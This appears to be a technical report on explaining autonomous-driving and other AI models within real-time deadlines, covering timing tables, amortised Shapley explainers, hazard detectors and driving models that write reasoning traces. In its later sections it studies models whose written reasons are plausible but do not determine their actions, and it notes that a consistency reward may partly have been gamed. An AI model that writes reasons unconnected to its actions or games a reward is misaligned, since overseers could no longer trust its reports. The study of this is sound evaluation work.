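Researchers call the pre-trained networks behind the 0.4-millisecond figure *amortised explainers*. The obvious way to train one is to calculate Shapley values for thousands of inputs and have the network imitate them, but this needs an enormous number of passes. FastSHAP avoids calculating them. In each training step, it takes an input, has the explainer guess the scores, picks a random subset of features and runs the model on that subset alone. The loss is the squared difference

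[f(S) − f(none) − (sum of the scores for the features in S)]²

This applies KernelSHAP's fitting problem to the whole training set. Jethani and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained explainer would output the exact Shapley values if its scores are made to add up to the right total.

Training in *CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has two stages. First, for each input, the program makes dozens or hundreds of copies with random features masked and keeps the one that changes the model's output least. The network learns to give that copy and the original similar internal codes, and to give other inputs different ones. This stage needs no Shapley values. In the second stage, a small final network learns from a limited set of carefully calculated examples to turn the codes into scores. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this set was 5 percent of the 50,000 training images.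 Each example took 2,048 samples, so the 2,500 images required about 5 million passes through the model.

The next table applies the formula for T, assuming that a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, a backward pass takes 20, and there is no batching. The 200 steps for a counterfactual are only an illustration.

| Method | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP or CoRTX | 1 forward, through the explainer | 0.01 s if it is as large as the model |
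| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 s |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | 20 forward, 20 backward | 0.6 s |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.5 s |
| Counterfactual search, 200 steps | 200 forward, 200 backward | 6 s |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 2,000 forward | 20 s |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 5,000 forward | 50 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 30 features | About 1 billion forward | 124 days |

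*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists similar amounts of computation but multiplies the amount for KernelSHAP by the number of features. Jethani and colleagues count one evaluation per subset, which fits the algorithm better.

### Published timings

The CIFAR-10 timings in Chuang and colleagues' survey come largely from Jethani and colleagues, who timed explanations for 1,000 images on a Tesla V100, a data-centre processor from 2017. The next table converts their results to times per image. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation that passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. To test the importance scores, Jethani and colleagues removed image regions in order of importance and measured how quickly the classification changed (*exclusion*, lower is better), then did the reverse, adding the most important regions first (*inclusion*, higher is better).

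| Method | Time per image | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 ms | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 55 ms | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 60 ms | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DeepSHAP | 323 ms | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 27.2 s | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Five of these six times match the survey. The survey gives 0.4 milliseconds for the sixth, FastSHAP, but the original figure of 0.04 minutes per 1,000 images equals 2.4 milliseconds per image. FastSHAP was therefore about 11,000 times faster than KernelSHAP, rather than the nearly 70,000 times implied by the survey's figure. The correction matters little for the braking car, which travels about 3 centimetres in 2.4 milliseconds at 50 km/h.

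Jethani and colleagues enlarged the 32-by-32-pixel images to 224 by 224 for the network, so their times apply to the larger size. The times are also averages over 1,000 images. If the explainer processed those images in batches, a single image would take longer than 2.4 milliseconds, and a car can't wait to collect a batch of camera frames.

The KernelSHAP time is consistent with the number of passes. By default, the software uses 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature, or 2,440 for 196 regions, which implies 11 milliseconds per pass. KernelSHAP took 65 seconds per image on a second set of photographs, enlarged or cropped to the same size, so the running time of the same method on the same processor can vary by more than a factor of two.

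Recent papers report similar times for the fast methods. In *Fusion-CAM* (2026), Grad-CAM averages 0.023 seconds, the same as in 2021, while Score-CAM, which reruns the model with the image masked by each feature map in turn, takes 3.4 seconds. In *Extremal Contours*, a variant called Grad-CAM++ takes 0.020 seconds. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which uses satellite and aerial images, reports 0.12 seconds for Grad-CAM and 28.6 for LIME. The networks and processors differ, so these numbers don't show how much hardware has improved, but even on newer equipment LIME and Score-CAM take far longer than a 100-millisecond control cycle. Grad-CAM's times vary fivefold across these papers, so a published time is a poor predictor of how long a method will take on another system.

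The times per image exclude training, which took 694 minutes for FastSHAP on CIFAR-10. FastSHAP makes up that time after about 1,500 images if it replaces KernelSHAP, but only after about 2 million if it replaces Grad-CAM. At ten frames a second, 2 million images is about 57 hours of driving. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that training FastSHAP for BERT, a language model, was unstable and took three days on one A100 processor. Limited memory meant the explainer could learn from only 32 altered copies of each text.

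### What speed gives up

For sampling methods, fewer passes mean larger random errors. Jethani and colleagues measured how many passes each method needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, sampling features in random orders needed 300 to 1,000, and pairing each order with its reverse needed 200 to 500. With fewer passes, these methods are both slower and less accurate than FastSHAP. Mainali and colleagues note that LIME can name slightly different features each time it explains the same case. A doctor who opened the same sepsis alert twice might therefore see different reasons for it. Software could prevent this by fixing the random numbers, but the explanation would be no more accurate.

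The next table, from Chuang and colleagues' survey, shows the error and computing time of each method for a model with 13 features that predicts income from census data. Error is the distance from the exact Shapley values. SHEAR is a sampling method that tries only the combinations of features that interact most.

| Method | Time per case | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 4,000 permutations | 987 ms | 0.0021 |
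| SHEAR | 14.1 ms | 0.0019 |
| CoRTX | 0.15 ms | 0.0070 |

CoRTX is more than 6,000 times faster than SHAP but has about three times the error. SHEAR is 70 times faster than SHAP and loses no accuracy, so it is the better choice wherever 14 milliseconds is fast enough. The survey lists 5.8536 as the error of the exact calculation, but exact values have no error, so this seems to be its running time in seconds.

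With images, nobody can calculate the exact values, and the results depend more on the test. In Jethani and colleagues' experiment, FastSHAP scored 0.42 on exclusion, where lower is better, far ahead of KernelSHAP at 0.64. In the CoRTX experiments, which used a smaller network, CoRTX scored 0.373, KernelSHAP 0.395 and FastSHAP 0.420. KernelSHAP's result also depends on how it fills in the hidden parts of an image. When Jethani and colleagues used a network trained on partly hidden images to help with this, KernelSHAP's exclusion score improved to 0.54 and its inclusion score rose to 0.86, the best of any method they tested. These experiments support the claim that amortised explainers can compete with slow methods on familiar images, but they do not settle which is more accurate.

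Grad-CAM loses some accuracy as well as resolution. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, cites a comparison in which Score-CAM and two other methods did better than Grad-CAM on tests that add or remove pixels. The review still recommends Grad-CAM and its close variants as a first diagnostic tool because they are fast.

The most serious weakness of an amortised explainer is that it may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Jethani and colleagues' proof covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training set. The explainer's heatmap for a pedestrian in a carnival costume will look as reliable as one for a pedestrian in a coat. Reviewers most need an explanation in these unusual cases, because the driving model is also more likely to be wrong on them.

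*GRAIL* (2026) gives some evidence of how training data shapes these errors. It trains a FastSHAP-style network to explain signals such as electrocardiograms, and simulates missing parts by filling them in from other recordings, which produces unnatural signals. The fast explainer did well on unnatural signals but was only competitive on realistic ones. Its scores changed less than the slow version's when the signal shifted in time, because the slow version uses fixed regions.

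CXPlain, another amortised explainer, can help catch some of these failures by estimating how uncertain each score is. According to the survey, these estimates track the quality of the scores on new data. Another check, which takes less computation, is to add up the scores and compare the total with f(all) − f(none). A large gap shows that something is wrong, but individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small. If the uncertainty is high or the gap is large, the system can withhold the fast explanation and save the input for a slower method.

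### Testing a method on the deployment hardware

Pass counts are enough to rule methods out, but before relying on a method, the team has to time it on the computer that will run it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) reports timings from a development machine and warns against treating them as delays on the small chip for which it selects methods.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares exact methods for trees, but its timing procedure also works for other methods. It discards three warm-up calls, then times complete calls to the explainer and reports the median. It waits for the graphics processor to finish before stopping the clock, because otherwise the measured time can leave out work still in progress. The team should feed in inputs one at a time if they will arrive that way, and keep the rest of the driving or hospital software running during the test. It should also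 time the first call after start-up separately, since a real user may have to wait for it.

Measuring tail latency takes many more runs than measuring a median. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), one inference on the main processor of a Jetson Orin Nano took from about 80 to 250 milliseconds. A handful of runs would easily miss the slowest times. Estimating the 99.9th percentile takes about 10,000 runs, so that about ten fall beyond it. Those runs take about 17 minutes if the method takes 100 milliseconds per run, and about three days if it takes 27 seconds.

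The same test should measure accuracy against a slow reference. For Shapley values, the reference should be the exact values where possible, and otherwise KernelSHAP with enough samples that the scores stop changing. A few hundred inputs may be enough if they include unusual ones, such as night scenes or rare findings, and the team reports results for those separately. The reference must fill in missing features the same way as the fast method, or their scores could differ even if the fast method is accurate. Running the reference twice with different random seeds shows how much its scores vary, and no fast method can be expected to match it more closely than that. Grad-CAM doesn't estimate Shapley values, so the exclusion and inclusion tests suit it better.

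*OperatorSHAP* (2026) presents results in a useful way, plotting each slow method's median time and accuracy as the number of steps or subsets increases, with the amortised explainer as a horizontal line. On such a plot, the team can look for the setting with the smallest error whose tail latency fits the budget. If that error is too large for the decision, the system has to compute the explanation off the critical path.

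## Explanations fast enough for a vehicle's control cycle

By the time a car brakes for a pedestrian, its software has usually computed most of what a fast explanation needs. It has detected an object, classified it as a person, predicted where that person will go and compared several possible paths. Copying those values to a monitor or a display takes almost no time. If those values don't cover a hazard, the designer can add a heatmap that needs one extra backward pass, or a small detector trained in advance on a larger model's judgements. All of these methods can fit into a 100-millisecond control cycle because none of them generates text while the car is moving.

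### Values the system already has

Many planners give each candidate manoeuvre a cost and choose the cheapest. For the pedestrian, the costs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Discomfort | Lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Swerve left | 25 | 10 | 1 | 36 |
| Brake | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

Braking has a total penalty 60 points lower than keeping speed, because its penalty is 78 points lower for collision risk and 18 points higher for discomfort and time. A few subtractions produce the explanation "braked: pedestrian, right". This explanation is faithful to the choice of manoeuvre, since the planner chose by these totals, but it doesn't show why the detector identified a pedestrian. If the detector had missed the person, the collision penalty for keeping speed would have been near zero, and the explanation for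 driving on would have looked just as sound.

A network that turns camera images directly into a path has no such table. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give it something similar. The system, CW-Net, ran on a real car whose planner scores candidate paths. Its explanations are built in, because the choice of path depends partly on named concepts. MIT News gives "approaching pedestrians" as an example.

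The concepts helped people anticipate what the car would do, but they were often inaccurate. In the 2024 preprint, the concept predictions had an F1 score of 0.31, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A concept can therefore cause the car's choice and still describe the street incorrectly. Motional, the self-driving company that took part, says the paper has since appeared in *Nature*. The published figures may differ.

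### Heatmaps and attention scores

*Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM to YOLOv5, a common object detector. This still takes only one backward pass, but it produces a separate heatmap for each of the detector's output layers. A variant restricts the heatmap to one detected object, such as a pedestrian. If this took the 23 milliseconds that Jethani and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM on another network, it would fit into the control cycle but use almost a quarter of it, on a processor shared with the driving software.

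Nobody can read the heatmap in that time. A program could reduce it to a single number, such as the share of the heat inside the pedestrian's box, and treat a low share as a sign that the detector was responding to the background. The team would have to show that a low share predicts wrong detections before relying on it.

*XAI-Interpreter* (2025) supplements Grad-CAM heatmaps with scores meant for direct use by planning, control and safety software. It gives each nearby moving object a score from 0 to 1 for its influence on the car's behaviour. It has run only in simulation and has no published timings. The scores come from each object's size, speed, position and orientation relative to the car, so they seem to measure how much the object *should* matter. If the planner ignored a cyclist, the cyclist's score could still be high. The scores are therefore a useful independent check on the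 planner but a poor explanation of its decisions.

### LSRE: a small detector trained by a large model

Some hazards depend on social rules that are hard to program, such as stopping for a school bus or making way for an ambulance. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, can often recognise these situations but is too slow for a vehicle's control cycle. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model only during training.

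Training begins with recorded drives in the CARLA simulator. At every tenth frame, the vision-language model judges whether the scene contains a risk, using four camera views, the car's current state, its movement since the last judged frame and the previous judgement. The next nine frames get the same label, on the assumption that the situation changes slowly.

A second network, called a world model, compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, z, and learns to predict how z will change. A small classifier, g, then learns to turn z into a score that is positive for safe scenes and negative for unsafe ones. For each frame, the training penalty is

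max(0, δ − y × g(z))

where y is the label and δ is the margin by which the score should be on the correct side of zero. Cheng and colleagues define y as 0 or 1, but the formula works only if safe frames have y = 1 and unsafe frames y = −1. With δ = 1, an unsafe frame that scores −0.4 has a penalty of 0.6, and one that scores −2 has none.

In the car, LSRE runs without the vision-language model. It scores the current frame, uses the world model to simulate the next 50 frames (five seconds) and adds up all 51 scores. The designer can give later frames less weight. Cheng and colleagues call this sum a conservative estimate of risk, but safe frames can outweigh a short danger. If 41 frames score +1 and 10 score −2, the unweighted total is +21, which counts as safe. Using the lowest score instead of the sum would be more cautious.

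A filter keeps the warning from flickering by switching it on when the score falls below a low threshold and off only when the score rises above a higher one.

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE on approaching emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses. Each situation had a familiar version with plenty of training data and a new version with only ten training clips. They compared LSRE with GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model that judged every frame through a cloud service.

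| | GPT-5-mini through the cloud | LSRE |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 2,917 ms | 9.44 ms |
| 95th percentile time | 3,706 ms | 11.91 ms |
| Accuracy, familiar version | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Unsafe frames caught, familiar version | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, new version | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Unsafe frames caught, new version | 89.7% | 87.4% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 40 metres in the cloud model's median time and 13 centimetres in LSRE's. Part of that 300-fold difference is network delay. Cheng and colleagues put the usual time for a vision-language model at more than 200 to 800 milliseconds per frame, which would still be too slow for the control cycle. They timed LSRE on a workstation with a data-centre-class graphics processor, so the team would have to repeat the test on the car's computer. Each timing also comes from only 100 queries, too few to estimate 99.9th-percentile latency.

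LSRE also seems to give much earlier warnings, on average 2.5 seconds before the annotated start of the hazard, but this result needs some caution. For roadworks the average lead was 3.3 seconds, but the ten-second clips contain only about 3.3 to 4.2 seconds of safe frames. If the lead times come from the same clips, the warning must often have been on from near the beginning. A detector that warned in every scene with traffic cones would score well on this measure.

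The false-alarm test gives some reassurance. Over 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, LSRE wrongly flagged 8.29 percent of frames without the filter and 0.98 percent with it. At ten frames a second, 0.98 percent is about 350 frames an hour. Cheng and colleagues don't report the number of separate alarms, which is what passengers would notice, but if each alarm lasted one second, there would be about 35 an hour. The normal drives also contained none of the hazards LSRE looks for, and may have had few scenes that resemble them, such as a parked ambulance.

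### What a risk flag leaves out

The vision-language model could describe the hazard, but LSRE outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives a fuller description, naming the hazardous objects, their locations and the unsafe behaviour they imply, and suggesting a safe response.

The missing detail limits how the car can respond. The car should stop for a school bus, pull aside for an ambulance and perhaps change lanes for roadworks. A flag that doesn't distinguish these cases supports only a general response such as slowing down, which may make things worse if the car is in front of an ambulance and doesn't move aside. *Vision and Language* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares scenes with text descriptions to produce a fast hazard signal, but the signal covers the whole scene and doesn't depend on the category of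 hazard.

A designer could recover some of the detail by training a separate output for each rule, so the warning becomes "school bus" or "ambulance behind". This should add little computing time, since all the outputs can share the same compressed scene. The warnings would still leave out anything the designer had not listed in advance. For later review, the car can save the flagged frames and a large model can describe them after the drive, but that description would be a new judgement of the scene, not an account of why LSRE raised the flag.

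### Checking a claim of "real-time" explanation

Researchers sometimes call an explanation "real-time" without comparing it with a deadline. *A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines two of the slower methods from the previous section. It runs LIME on all the features, selects the most important ones, and runs SHAP only on those. The final score for each selected feature is a weighted average of the two results. The paper reports these times on a small Jetson Nano computer and calls them "optimal for onboard computations":

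| Network | Time | Control cycles of 100 ms | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 s | 2.8 | 3.9 m |
| ResNet-50 | 0.571 s | 5.7 | 7.9 m |
| SegNet | 3.889 s | 38.9 | 54 m |

All three take longer than one control cycle. A newer computer would have to be 2.8 times faster just to fit the ResNet-18 explanation into one cycle, and that would leave no time for driving. The paper's comparison with other methods is also puzzling, because it gives 3.92 seconds for the hybrid on SegNet and 4.0 for LIME alone, although the hybrid has to run LIME first. According to the paper's conclusion, the computing time SHAP adds is still a problem on board.

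The design makes the delay worse because it also uses the feature scores to adjust the driving policy, so the car can't choose an action until LIME and SHAP have finished. A safer version would drop this adjustment and run the explainer on a copy of the image.

With that change, the method would be fast enough for several uses. An engineer in the passenger seat during a test drive could see an explanation a third to half a second after the car brakes. A remote operator working out why a stopped car won't move could wait four seconds. The method could also explain selected frames after a drive, but probably not all of them. An hour of driving recorded at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames, which would take 2.8 hours to explain with ResNet-18 and nearly 39 hours with SegNet.

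Slower methods are still useful during development. Hogan trained a detector on images with an artificial marker placed over the cars, then checked KernelSHAP heatmaps for signs that the detector relied on the marker. Finding such a fault before release can prevent a crash, while showing the same heatmap on a dashboard would change nothing during the drive.

### What a monitor can do with the signal

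A runtime monitor can act on a fast signal within the same control cycle. For example, it might brake if the planned path crosses the pedestrian's predicted position. This protects the pedestrian only if the monitor has a source of information that the planner has not already processed incorrectly. In the road tests by Kenny and colleagues, the planner failed to respond to a cyclist, and a rule-based backup stopped the car. A monitor that used only the planner's scores might not have detected the error.

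The car's response should match the reliability of the signal. Hard braking is justified when two sensors detect a pedestrian in the car's path. If the car braked hard at every LSRE flag, the reported false-alarm rate means it might do so for no reason many times an hour and risk being hit from behind. After a single flag, the car could ease off the accelerator and leave a larger gap, then brake harder if the flag persists or another sensor confirms the hazard. Cheng and colleagues have not yet connected LSRE to any such response, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

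Slowing down also gives a slower model time to assess the hazard. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system based on this idea. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model converts the list into numbers that a program compares with records of normal trips. This takes about 53 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. If the scene is unusual, a large language model decides whether to continue or to take one of several prepared recovery paths. While the large model runs, the controller makes only movements that keep all those paths possible, which usually means slowing down.

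The experiments used drones, but a car faces the same timing problem. Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 deliveries and gave the large model 1.5 seconds to answer. AESOP reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that prepared recovery paths but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of cases, and one that began planning a recovery only after the danger appeared did so in 15 percent.

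The fast detector misses more hazards than a larger, slower model. Given a perfect list of the objects in simulated driving scenes, the small language model caught 69 percent of the hazards and raised false alarms in 5 percent of normal scenes. The larger model caught 95 percent with the same false-alarm rate but took 320 milliseconds, too long for a 100-millisecond cycle. A third version, which worked directly on images, caught 86 percent with the same false-alarm rate, but that rate was 57 percent when its stored examples came only from other routes.

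### When the explanation is late or missing

AESOP's guarantee holds only if the large model answers within the time allowed. On the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in 3.1 seconds. Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the system should do if time runs out. A sensible default is to commit to the safest recovery path while all the paths are still available, and to ignore any answer that arrives later.

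With simpler explanations too, the braking software should never wait for the explainer. It sends the brake command and puts a copy of its inputs and outputs where the explainer can read them. If the explainer is busy, newer data overwrites the old, so a queue can't build up and delay the driving software. Each explanation includes the time of the frame it describes, and the display or monitor discards it if it is too old. Otherwise, a heatmap from two seconds ago could appear beside a scene in which the pedestrian has already crossed.

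If the heatmap fails, the car can keep driving and show a short label or nothing. If LSRE stops producing results, however, the monitor must not treat the missing warning as a sign of safety. It might tolerate two missed cycles, then lower the car's speed limit, and start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if LSRE doesn't recover. Any working safety check can apply the brakes without confirmation from LSRE, but a missing or late result should not release them.

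The car can avoid many late explanations by checking how busy its processor is before it starts one. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, use such a check to choose how much computation a driving model should do in each cycle. On a shared processor with a varying load, their full model took 226 milliseconds against a limit of 180. SlackDrive predicts the time for each setting as

predicted time = normal time × (recent load + safety factor × recent variation)

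where a load of 1 means that the model is running at its normal speed. It picks the best setting that should finish in time, or the fastest if none will. With a limit of 130 milliseconds and late plans counted as zero, it scored 76.7 on a driving benchmark, compared with 63.0 for the best fixed setting.

An explainer can use the same formula, but it can also skip a run. Suppose a heatmap normally takes 20 milliseconds, recent runs have taken 1.3 times as long as normal, the variation is 0.2 and the safety factor is 3. The predicted time is 20 × (1.3 + 0.6) = 38 milliseconds. If only 30 milliseconds are free, the car skips the heatmap for that frame. When the load estimates are exact, a factor of 3 limits the chance of a late result to at most 10 percent. Guaranteeing 0.1 percent would take a factor of about 32 and raise the predicted time to 152 milliseconds, so it is more practical to let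 some heatmaps run late and discard them.

The team can test the separation by making the explainer fail on purpose. On a closed track, they stop the explainer, slow it down or make it return nonsense while the car brakes for a dummy pedestrian. If the time from detection to braking increases, either braking still depends on the explainer or the explainer is taking computing power from the driving software.

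## Driving models that write out their reasons

LSRE leaves its vision-language model out of the car because that model takes too long to generate text. Some newer systems generate text on board and use it to drive. A *driving vision-language-action model* takes camera images and produces text and a planned path. The model writes the text, called a *reasoning trace*, before or alongside its action, and developers present it as the model's reasons. For the braking car, the trace might be "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". If the trace determined the path, every plan would come with a faithful explanation in plain words. Researchers have tested whether it does, mostly on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models.

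### From camera images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA described the design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In its tests, the model receives images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion. An encoder turns each image into *tokens*, the units a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for physical tasks, processes these tokens and writes the reasoning trace one token at a time.

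A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It corrects them in steps:

new values = old values + step size × v(old values, images and motion, text)

Here v is a correction the network has learned to calculate. With a step size of 0.2, five steps turn the random values into a plan for the next 6.4 seconds. Both the text and the processed images are inputs to v, so the action expert can respond to the pedestrian through the sentence, the images or both, and the design alone doesn't show which.

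Alpamayo learns to write traces from 700,000 labelled video segments. For each segment, the labeller first lists the things that may have influenced the driver, using only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the text can't cite anything that happened later. The labeller then picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, such as "yield" or "lane change", and writes a short text that links the decision to its causes. People label around a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. Neither has access to what the recorded driver was thinking, so Alpamayo learns to write the reason an observer would give for the driver's decision.

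### What the sentence costs in time

The action expert needs the finished text, which puts the trace on the critical path. NVIDIA gives this breakdown:

| Version | Processing the input | Writing the trace | Producing the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20 ms | – | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 20 ms | 70 ms (40 tokens) | 9 ms | 99 ms |
| Path also written token by token | 20 ms | 70 ms (40 tokens) | 222 ms (127 tokens) | 312 ms |

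At 50 km/h, the car travels almost a metre while the model writes its 40 tokens. Each token takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a 41-token trace would push the total time past a 100-millisecond control cycle. These timings come from NVIDIA, the model's developer, and are for an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. NVIDIA reports a single total with no tail latency, and that total excludes the time taken by the cameras, control program and brakes.

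NVIDIA later released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026 and Alpamayo 2 Super in August (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026, *Drive the Thoughts*). The 99-millisecond figure should not be assumed to hold for either, because the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and a larger model usually takes longer per token on the same hardware.

### What the reasoning improved

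To test whether writing out reasons improves driving, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model that was trained on the same data but outputs only a path. Each model drove 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives.

| | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounters | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
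| Distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| Same, counting only at-fault encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The drop from 17 to 11 percent is four or five scenarios. The difference in close encounters is less than one scenario and well within the stated uncertainty. The other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the test can't show how they would respond to it. The results support a modest gain in staying on the road, but not a reduction in collisions.

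Tests on recorded drives are a better argument for the extra 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA had the model generate six paths and measured how far the best one was from the human driver's. On ordinary scenes, a model with 0.5 billion parameters and reasoning had an average error of 0.955 metres, slightly lower than the 0.976 metres of a model six times as large without reasoning. On hard scenes, reasoning reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. A model that named only simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving a causal sentence achieved about half of that reduction, with an error of 0.93 metres.

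None of this shows that the content of the sentence affects how the car drives. Training on reasons may improve the model's image processing, and writing 40 tokens gives it more computation before it acts.

### Better reasons, worse agreement

After training on labelled examples, the model sometimes planned a path that didn't match its written reasoning. At a stop sign, for instance, it wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA addressed this with reinforcement learning. The model generates several reasoning traces and paths for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

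One reward came from a large reasoning model that graded each trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. A second reward, for consistency, was 1 if the movements in the path matched those described in the text and 0 otherwise. A third penalised unsafe paths. NVIDIA added them one at a time to the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Reasoning score | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
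|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reward for consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With only the reward for reasoning, the grader scored the traces almost 50% higher, but they predicted the car's actions less well. The grader measures plausibility, since it compares one text with another and has no information about how the model chose its path. Adding the consistency reward restored the agreement between the traces and the car's actions and also made the paths more accurate. But NVIDIA used the same kind of matching to define the reward and the consistency score, so some of the rise to 0.85 may come from the model learning to satisfy the matching rule.

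Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the model's written reasons fitted each scene. The driving path often improved even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the model can learn to drive better without writing better reasons.

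### Agreement and dependence

If the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" and plans a stop, the text and the path are *consistent*. A researcher can test whether the path *depends causally* on the text by keeping the same images, replacing the sentence with "the way is clear, continue" and generating the path again. If the new path still includes a stop, the sentence did not determine the stop. The model may have derived both the text and the path from the images.

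In symbols, the test looks at

P(path | images, do(text = t′))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the text to t′ instead of letting the model write it. If changing t′ leaves these probabilities unchanged, the text has no causal effect on the path, however well the two usually agree. Foutter and colleagues prove one direction of the relationship. A model whose decisions pass entirely through its text will produce consistent traces, but a model with consistent traces may still bypass the text.

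### Editing the text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models. They let each model write its trace, edited it, fed it back and generated a new path from the same images. Any change of wording might disturb a model a little, so they also fed back a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

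effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras. The next table gives the results in metres. The researchers used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, both collections of recorded drives.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
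|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text that AutoVLA and ORION wrote changed their driving paths more than changing its meaning did. Replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length also had a larger effect than any change of meaning. The two models seem to need some text in the expected place, but its content has little influence on their paths.

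Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, changed its path after all three changes to the text's meaning. These moved the path 14 to 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did, and the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres. The text therefore influences this model, but much less than the images do.

The difference between the two Alpamayo models may come from training. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 weights they tested were trained only on labelled examples, without the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA described in the original paper. The Alpamayo-R1 row therefore does not show whether NVIDIA's consistency reward works. Alpamayo 1.5 did receive reinforcement learning, and negated and borrowed decisions had much larger effects on it, which is consistent with reinforcement learning having strengthened the link from text to path.

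Blanking every camera is an extreme change to measure against, so a shift of 19 percent doesn't mean that the text accounts for 19 percent of the decision. The car might also need to move only slightly to follow an edit. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by a metre or two, while changing "stop" to "continue" could move its end by tens of metres. A better baseline would be the path the car would take if it followed the edited text completely.

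If changing the written reasons has little effect on what the car does, the driving isn't necessarily at fault. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone has changed the text to "the way is clear", the car should stop anyway. But then an investigator can't treat the text as the cause of the stop.

Yu and colleagues report that *VLADriveBench* (2026), which also altered traces, similarly found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions while ORION's does not. The studies differ more in how they describe Alpamayo 1.5 than in what they found.

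### Removing objects and checking directions

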